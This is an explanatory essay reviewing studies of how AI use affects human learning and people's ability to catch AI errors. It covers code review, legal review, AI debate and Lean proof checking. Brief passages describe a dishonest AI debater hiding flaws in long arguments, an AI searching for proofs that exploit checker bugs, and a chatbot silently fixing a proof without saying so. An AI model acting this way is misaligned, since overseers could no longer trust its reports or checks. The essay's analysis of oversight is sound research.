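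The harm looks real, but for fractions it was modest once the groups were comparable. It may also reflect effort more than ability. Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour, and someone who has just lost an AI that answers in seconds may be less willing to work through a fraction by hand. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the kind of learning that software engineers do at work. They gave 52 engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write correct code for both tasks. The chatbot group didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on average in a 27-point quiz taken straight afterwards without AI. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in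 code), probably because engineers without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior. Engineers at every level of experience scored lower on average with the chatbot, so people with established careers can evidently fail to pick up a new skill too.

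Trials like these depend on the comparison group working without AI. In two early pilots, Shen and Tamkin found that a quarter to a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. They then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online, and undetected cheating could have distorted their results in either direction.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points people lost for requesting help. They asked 124 adults with university degrees to solve puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Everyone began and ended with unaided puzzles. In a 20-minute phase between these, one group had no help, while two others could ask to see the position of an object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request subtracted either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

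All three groups got faster at the puzzles. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 with no help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if easy help slows learning, but the evidence is weak, because a difference as large as the one between cheap help and no help would arise by chance almost one time in ten even if help had no effect. At the end, the cheap-help group was as accurate as the others but took longer, about 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for the no-help group.

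Wu and colleagues' participants improved in every group, so those who could easily get help hadn't lost a skill, but at worst had gained less of one. Trattner (2026) makes the general point in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that people who score below those who practised unaided haven't necessarily got worse. These trials are therefore evidence about never-skilling and provide little evidence about deskilling.

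### Trials in which AI users did as well or better

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more with AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI system, and the others could use only ordinary sources. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students with access to AI got about 63% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the others.

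The difference is 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are), enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. A week later, the students who'd had AI still led by about 5 percentage points on new questions. They also wrote clearer and more relevant essays, this time without AI.

Students with access to AI were more likely to cheat on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the students' gain on that test, and it can't directly explain their lead a week later on different questions.

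The gain probably has more to do with which work the AI took over. Students with AI spent no less time on the task, but they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The test measured what they knew about the topic, and drafting sentences may not be the best way to learn about a topic. In the maths and fraction trials, by contrast, the AI could do exactly what the later test required. This difference fits Ide's result that automating work does no damage if novices weren't learning from it.

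The fixed time slot also helped. Contractor and Reyes warn that they measured learning per minute. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish early, and they could learn less in total even if they learn more per minute. The benefits were smallest for the students with the lowest grades.

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) reports a trial in which AI made no detectable difference to learning. In the trial, 117 university students spent two hours reading about the future of education and writing an essay in English, their second language. They then had an hour to revise it with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a writing checklist, or with no help. ChatGPT improved the essays. But on tests taken within a day, the groups did not differ in how much they had learned or how well they could apply it to a new subject.

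That doesn't show that AI is harmless, because each group had 25 to 35 people, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Contractor and Reyes found. ChatGPT was also available only for the revision, after everyone had studied the material for two hours without it.

The students with ChatGPT read less while revising and kept returning to it to improve and assess their essays. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that handing over planning and self-checking in this way can also weaken motivation. But students' self-reported motivation did not differ significantly in the essay trial, and students in Contractor and Reyes's trial enjoyed the task more with AI.

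Contractor and Reyes collected 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This counts against the claim that practising with AI usually harms learning. But the average combines results from ordinary chatbots with results from AI tutors that researchers designed to teach, so it's a poor guide to what happens when a junior employee uses a chatbot to finish the day's work.

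### Whether the effects last

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui had business students in Brazil study AI and machine learning, either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the other group.

Barcaui assigned 120 students to the two groups, but the reported statistics imply that only about 85 took the test. If different kinds of student dropped out of each group, the comparison could be misleading. The students also organised their own study. As PsyPost notes in its account of the trial, AI tools can speed up initial learning, so the ChatGPT group may have remembered less because they studied for less time. That would still be a drawback of using AI, but a teacher could reduce it by setting more work.

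The table shows the results on a common scale where possible. A negative number means people who had practised with AI did worse than the comparison group.

| Trial | People analysed | Delay before the test | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | None | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | None | About 0 |
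| Liu and colleagues, fractions with pretest | 585 | None | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | None | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | None | −0.74 |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap help | 124 in all groups | Short break | Slower, equally accurate |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | None | +0.27 |
| *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* | 117 in all groups | Up to a day | None detected |
| Contractor and Reyes | 204 | About a week | +0.27 |
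| Barcaui | About 85 | 45 days | −0.68 |

All the trials here that found harm, except Barcaui's, tested people in the same session, so nobody knows whether those losses would have lasted until the next day. Contractor and Reyes cite two more trials with delayed tests, one of writing cover letters after a day and one of modifying code after a week. Both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations. The delayed tests therefore lean slightly towards benefit, but there are very few of them, and the one with by far the longest delay found harm.

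### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Many researchers attribute the mixed results to differences in how people use the AI. On this view, people who ask it for answers learn less than they would without it, while people who ask for explanations learn as much or more.

In the fraction trial with a pretest, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern when they watched recordings of their engineers. Four who left all the coding to the chatbot averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two who had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%.

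These comparisons are weak evidence because people chose how to use the AI. Careful and curious people are probably more likely to ask for explanations, and would probably have done well anyway. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 12% who said they had ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who never had one. Ignoring the chatbot wouldn't have taught them anything about fractions, so they were probably more skilled or more motivated to begin with, even though a pretest of three easy problems had shown no significant difference. If self-selection can produce this gap of 12 percentage points, it could also produce the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

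The pattern is also less clear in Contractor and Reyes's data than in their summary. On the knowledge test a week later, students who had mostly let the AI do the work for them still scored 0.19 standard deviations above the comparison group, against 0.29 for students who had worked alongside the AI. Neither figure is statistically significant. The contrast is sharper for essays, where students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had it, but no better ones after it was gone.

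Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent thinking before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. A person who struggles for two minutes and then asks may learn more than one who asks immediately. Here too, though, participants chose how long to struggle.

A stronger test assigns the kind of help at random, as Bastani and colleagues did when they gave some classes the guided tutor. The tutor largely removed the harm. Unlike the plain chatbot, it gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. So the trial shows that the tool's design matters, but not how much of the improvement came from withholding answers.

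Other trials suggest that AI can teach well when the person still has to do the task. Fan reviews one in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a maths trial with 274 people, in which hints written by ChatGPT produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with about 2% with no help.

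An AI can go too far in withholding answers. Fan also describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which specific instructions from the AI made students far more likely to revise their work than prompts that only asked them to reflect did. A novice may not know how to act on a question like "how could this be stronger?"

People also have to be willing to use a tool that makes them work out the answer. Bastani and colleagues had staff in every classroom to stop students from opening other websites. An employee on a deadline can switch from a guided tutor to a chatbot that gives the answer.

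### Beyond short trials of learners

Most of these trials gave people less than an hour with the AI. The students in Bastani and colleagues' trial had four sessions over a semester, which is still far less than using AI every working day for years. With longer use, the harm might build up, or people might learn which tasks they need to practise alone. Fan concludes that the existing evidence can't support a claim about whole populations in either direction.

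Trattner describes a longer, non-randomized study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, scores fell by an estimated 23% or so (1.3 standard deviations) on county-wide exams and about 7% on the entrance exams for senior high school and university. The county-wide drop is several times larger than the loss in most of the trials. Students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already falling behind, so the true effect could be much smaller.

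The trials also provide little evidence about experts who come to rely on AI, whom the colonoscopy studies examine. In all the trials described in detail here, people got help when they asked for it, usually from a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when AI agents carry out coding tasks with little input, because users no longer have to think about what to ask.

Nearly all these tests measured whether people could do a task themselves, not whether they could find errors in someone else's answer. This is the largest gap in the evidence on checking capacity. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest to testing error-finding, and the AI group trailed the comparison group most on these questions, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis of 52 people. A person can also have one ability without the other. A patient who could never calculate a drug dose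 may still notice that forty tablets a day is absurd, and a pharmacist who could calculate it may approve a wrong dose because of automation bias.

Trattner proposes a trial that would directly measure people's ability to check claims. Some people would practise judging factual claims with an AI system that gives its verdict first, and others with one that makes them weigh the evidence before it reveals the verdict. A third group would practise without AI, and a fourth wouldn't practise at all. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims unaided. If people who had used AI did worse than those who practised alone but better than those who didn't practise, then practising with AI would have improved their checking, but less than practising alone would have.

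## Experiments on catching an AI's mistakes

The people in those trials worked after the AI was taken away, whereas someone who checks AI advice usually has the advice in front of them. They may miss an error because they lack the skill to find it, or because they have the skill but don't use it, as in automation bias.

Most experiments on error detection count how many errors people catch on the day of the test. A failure that day could have either cause, and almost none of the experiments follow the same people long enough to show a lasting loss of skill.

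### An average that hides missed errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to 416 online workers. The questions resemble those that arise when people oversee AI systems, such as whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted. Without AI help, people got 62.5% right, while Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%.

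People also answered the questions with one of two kinds of AI help. Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. Google's Gemini split a question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's split questions.

But accuracy fell sharply on the questions that the AI got wrong when it answered alone. Where Sonnet was wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% of the time when they saw its suggestions. Where Gemini was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions that the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's, which is why the averages hardly changed.

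In a made-up example, an AI system judges 100 insurance claims and gets 80 right. The table shows how many of the same claims a reviewer judges correctly.

| | 80 claims the AI got right | 20 claims the AI got wrong | All 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer working alone | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Reviewer who sees the AI's verdict | 68 | 4 | 72 |

The reviewer now catches 4 of the AI's mistakes instead of 12, but a manager who tracked only the total would see no change. Suppose every verdict is either "pay" or "refuse", and a senior colleague correctly settles each claim on which the reviewer and the AI disagree. The firm then makes 92 correct decisions if the reviewer works alone, but 84 if the reviewer sees the AI's verdicts first.

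The same calculation for Sonnet gives a ceiling of 78% when people work alone. The ceiling drops to about 72% by Shi and colleagues' formula when people have seen Sonnet's suggestions. Reaching either ceiling would require always knowing whether to believe the person or the AI. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing between the person and the AI, mostly based on how confident each was. On average, even the best rule did slightly worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

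Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI system would have helped less. Sonnet and Gemini shared more mistakes with each other than either shared with people. On the questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, the two models together could score at most 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for one model paired with people.

People with AI help were also worse at recognising dangerous robot plans, where the loss would matter most. They recognised 89.7% of these plans unassisted, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions, and 84.9% with Gemini's split questions.

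Deference to the AI may not fully explain people's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer to a lie-detection question was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. Yet the screen didn't show which answer Sonnet preferred. Perhaps the wrong answer came with a more convincing reason, or people found it plausible for the same reasons Sonnet preferred it. Gemini's method left people little to do but approve. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

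Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also used the AI's separate solo answer to judge whether it was wrong, but that answer didn't always match the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the solo models could search the web and the assistants could not. Weaker advice from the assistants may therefore explain much of the worst result, a 26-point fall on one set of factual questions with Sonnet's suggestions. It is less likely to explain the results on the dangerous plans, where the solo models had no such advantage.

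### Giving up a correct answer

Shi and colleagues compared different groups of people, so they can't show that anyone knew an answer and then abandoned it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first asked undergraduates to answer 30 two-option questions on their own, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and to rate their confidence in each answer. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each.

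The third of four experiments by Jones and colleagues had 420 participants. On the first four questions, the AI argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the last question, the researchers chose the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

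| Students who gave up their correct answer after a conversation | AI right on the four earlier questions | AI wrong on the four earlier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers as they went | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the correct answers were no less likely to follow an AI that had been wrong every time than one that had been right (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Students who did learn the answers became much warier of a bad AI, but two-thirds of those with a good one followed its advice the first time it was wrong. Experience may therefore not teach people when to doubt AI. Many people find out late or never whether AI advice was right, and those who do find out may have learned mainly that it is usually reliable.

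Five minutes is too short a time to lose a skill, so these results are evidence of automation bias, not of deskilling. But they probably overstate how much knowledge people failed to use. In the two earlier experiments, which used the same questions, students got about 49% right before any advice, no better than guessing, so some of the confident correct answers may have been lucky intuitions that were worth reconsidering.

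The AI also had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, unlike ordinary advice systems. When it gave only a one-line hint with no argument, 17% of students changed their answers, compared with 42% after a conversation. Much of the harm seems to come from fluent argument. Such argument may also be more effective from an AI, since participants in the fourth experiment followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

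### Hidden defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The researchers planted the errors in the agent's code, so they knew what a careful reviewer should find. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

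In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. They seldom missed defects out of laziness, since in 65 of the 71 cases they checked more than they were required to. Often their checks were too vague to help, as when they asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't understand what it meant.

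After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had really worked, then gave them three more. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They made some extra check about 91% of the time in both rounds. The biggest change was that they noticed the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their checks also seemed better aimed, although that difference could be due to chance.

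People can't learn much programming between two rounds of a laboratory session, so participants probably missed some mistakes in the first round because they didn't use skills they already had. Every participant saw their results, and there was no comparison group, so practice with these particular tasks may explain part of the gain. Some participants may just have become suspicious; one said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

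This alertness may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a run of good work could quickly make reviewers less alert in ordinary jobs.

The share of hidden defects that programmers fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A profession with less programming skill would therefore probably catch fewer defects, even if all its members were alert. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment doesn't show that the AI made anyone a worse reviewer, because it had no comparison group that reviewed the same code without an agent or believed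 that a person had written it.

### Feeling able to check

Confidence was a poor guide to performance in the coding experiment. People missed a hidden defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results barely reduced their confidence.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The results call for caution. Daily use of AI rose from 52% of participants to 96%. The share who felt able to check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%.

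All three figures appear to show a lasting loss of the ability to check AI answers, but they are self-reported. Hümmer and colleagues did not test whether participants could find an error. They suggest that future studies test this by giving people deliberately wrong AI solutions.

The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants and no comparison group, and some people left or joined between surveys. If five more people in the last survey had felt able to check, the share would have returned to about 91%. The fall might even be good news, because people who have run into more of an AI system's mistakes may have a more realistic idea of how hard those mistakes are to find.

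### Why court cases were easier to check

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, got much better results from reviewers who had AI help. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, provided the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases the court had approved and found that it should have refused 4% of them because of serious defects.

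They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review such cases with or without an AI assistant, which judged whether each case met seven requirements. The assistant raised the students' average accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut their reviewing time by about a quarter. It also helped them find some kinds of real defects. Students working alone noticed 11 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, and students with the assistant noticed 17.

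Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they tended to catch slightly fewer than students who never saw its advice. Shi and colleagues found the same tendency, but the harm was smaller here, partly because this assistant was right about 93% of the time. It made far fewer mistakes that could mislead students, and the benefit of its correct advice easily outweighed the harm.

The way the assistant presented its advice probably helped too. It answered narrow factual questions, such as whether the complaint gave the date of the last payment, and quoted the passage it relied on with a link to the page. Its software discarded any quotation it couldn't find in the case file. A student could therefore compare the AI's conclusion with the creditor's documents in seconds. In Shi and colleagues' study, participants who saw Sonnet's suggestions got a short reason for each one, which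 is much harder to check than a quotation.

The students also had good working conditions, with 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. A court attorney with four minutes per case might check fewer of the quotations or benefit even more from having them.

Worledge and colleagues didn't test an assistant without quotations, so they can't say how much each feature contributed. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict, which supports the role of evidence. Quotations are less useful when the AI has overlooked something, because there is no passage to check. They may also help less when checking a requirement takes more reasoning. To work out who had owned a debt, students had to follow a series of sales through the documents, and both groups found only three of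 the six defects.

Like the other experiments, this one measures present performance. Each student took part in one four-hour session, which is too short to show how relying on such an assistant every day affects people.

### Testing for a loss over years

Trattner uses the term "tool-removal cost" for the drop in accuracy when people lose access to an AI system, and points out that this drop doesn't measure lost skill. Someone may do 20 points better with the system than without it and still be as good alone as they ever were.

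Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims. Those who saw the AI's verdict first during practice later scored 89% on new claims with its help and 69% without it. Everyone judged the assisted claims first, so tiredness could explain some of the gap. The gap also doesn't show whether people had become worse at working alone. The AI was always right, so the study didn't test whether people could catch its mistakes.

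A four-week study that Trattner cites comes closer to measuring change over time. People judged new claims immediately after using an AI system, and their accuracy fell from week to week. But there was no comparison group without the AI, so accuracy may have fallen because the later claims were harder or because people grew bored.

A convincing test would begin by measuring how well people find errors before they use AI routinely. An employer could then introduce the AI in some randomly chosen offices several years before the others. Every year, people in all the offices would look for planted errors in new cases. The cases would have to be equally hard each year, so researchers could randomly divide a large set among the years. They would also need to follow up people who left, in case the best checkers were the most likely to leave.

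Each person would take two versions of the test, so that researchers could tell unused skill from lost skill. In the first, they would see AI advice, as they do at work, with no hint that anything was wrong. In the second, they would work without AI, know that the cases contained errors, have plenty of time and earn a bonus for each error they found. If scores fell only in the first version, people would still have the skill but would have stopped using it. If scores also fell in the second, and fell further than in offices without AI, the skill would have declined. Researchers could then give people a few days of practice to see how easily it came back.

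Trattner advises using simulations to study decisions in which mistakes could hurt someone, because withholding useful advice from people making real decisions would be wrong. The greater obstacle is probably that few employers would stop a comparison group from using AI for years. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. It could provide some of the missing evidence if they regularly test staff on cases without the AI assistant and compare them with colleagues who never had it.

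## When checking needs less skill than producing

The law students in Los Angeles did well partly because comparing a claim with a quotation takes less skill than finding the right passage in a case file. If most AI advice were similarly easier to check than to produce, people could lose much of their skill at producing answers and still catch the wrong ones. This is probably the best theoretical reason not to worry about declining expertise, and it is a very good one for some kinds of work.

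A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve. To check a finished grid, a child only has to look for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and check that nobody changed the printed clues. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that online encryption relies on the factors of very large numbers being hard to find but easy to check. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the answer, or whether the source is honest.

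The difficulty of checking depends on the claim. If an AI system says that a puzzle has a solution, a filled-in grid proves it, but if the system says that there is no solution, the checker may have to repeat the whole search. Likewise, a radiologist can look at a spot that an AI system has marked on a scan, but has to read the whole scan to find what the system missed. A lot of important advice is negative in this way, such as advice that a company's accounts contain no fraud or that a rival state is not preparing to attack.

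### Questioning a source that knows more

Sometimes a checker can get around this by asking questions that the source can't predict. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row less than once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, the colour-blind person can be confident that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

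*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, 1992) showed that a weak checker can verify much harder claims this way. Its example was the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Calculating it for a large table takes an enormous amount of work. The checker asks random questions, which make it almost certain that a source that gives a false answer about one table will have to give a false answer about a slightly smaller one. Once the table is down to a single number, the checker can see that the answer is wrong.

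The method works only for an exact claim about something that doesn't change during the questioning. The checker must be able to keep the random choices hidden, because a friend who sees the coin can cheat. The checker must also be able to verify the last, smallest answer alone.

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question in ordinary language while a person judges. Suppose the systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. The judge asks both for the total of each half. They must disagree about at least one half, so the judge splits that half in two and asks again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge reads to see which system is right about it.

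In theory, a debate between two AI systems lets a judge settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. But this assumes that the honest system can find the flaw in the other's case, and that the judge correctly decides the small point the debate finally narrows to. A dishonest system might build an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. The two systems also have to disagree, because the judge never hears about an error they share.

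Debate between AI systems has helped people find the right answer, though in a favourable setting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about stories they hadn't read. Those who judged a debate got 88% right, compared with 60% for those without one. The setting was favourable because the debaters could quote the story and software confirmed that the quotations were real. A dispute about whether to raise interest rates can't be settled by looking up a line in a text.

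### What Lean checks

Checking has kept up with AI best in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about the permanent. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the determinant has a well-known shortcut, and VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no comparable one.

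Anthropic's proof shows that, for a large table with n rows and n columns, any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant. A fixed power of n, such as n³, equals 2^(3 × log n). Because 4/3 is greater than 1, the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

Anthropic's 70-page paper has no human author, and no mathematician had checked it when it came out, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026). But it came with 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Aaronson (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026) says this certifies the result well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

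Proofs for human readers skip obvious steps, but as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, Lean needs every one. A part of Lean called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks the rules of logic. The person who runs it doesn't have to understand the proof. Checking can also be fast. In Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to accept the 17-million-line proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November.

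Until recently, translating a proof into this form was the slow step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. With AI, checking a proof therefore takes much less work, as does producing one.

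The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), accepts results verified in Lean but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". That fairly describes how most people will use Lean, although this authority is unusually open to challenge, because others can rerun the check if they have a big enough computer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who tried to check the Fermat proof, ran out of memory and had to use a machine that Anthropic provided.

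### What people still have to judge

Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to decide whether the statement means what it should. Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, but a mistake that makes a hard statement easy to prove is more dangerous.

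Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated a consequence of the Goldbach conjecture in Lean. The conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction, and Lean returns 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the altered statement for 20, because 6 − 20 came out as 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement was true, but it was no longer Goldbach's.

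Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about an OpenAI release, notes that a checker can read 12 statements instead of 249 pages. Checking was easier still for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

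Other statements are much harder to read. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Some people may also assume that a formal statement is a paper's main theorem when it isn't. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

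A valid Lean proof also doesn't mean that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. They also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For instance, one estimate is stronger in the paper than in the code. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that Lean hasn't shown it to be right. This matters for checking capacity because people will learn from the paper, not the code.

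Lean itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure for generating numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly old version of nanoda, an independent checker. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The false proof exploited both. Lean's kernel never inspected one part of it, and the old nanoda accepted that part. Unrelated bugs would rarely let the same honest mistake through, but an AI system searching for anything the checkers will accept may find a way past both.

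In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a deliberate search with AI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them, so a second checker does help.

Lean now has better proof checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under heavy human supervision, and a proof that anything it accepts is consistent. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and a bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors. A second version in another programming language reduces the risk from such a bug. Few people need to understand all this, but if nobody did, nobody could judge how far to trust a proof that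 Lean accepts.

A Lean certificate also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls the result the field's most important of the year so far. He also explains that it doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, because calculations that use only addition and multiplication may be much less powerful than what ordinary computers can do. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose only from 95% to 96%.

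Misjudging the importance of a result can do harm. Quanta Magazine describes rumours in late November that Anthropic had found a way to break the encryption behind much of the modern world. The actual algorithm needed a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, and it attacked a system that few people use. Even with a flawless proof about that algorithm, a bank wouldn't have known whether to replace its software.

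### Advice without a proof checker

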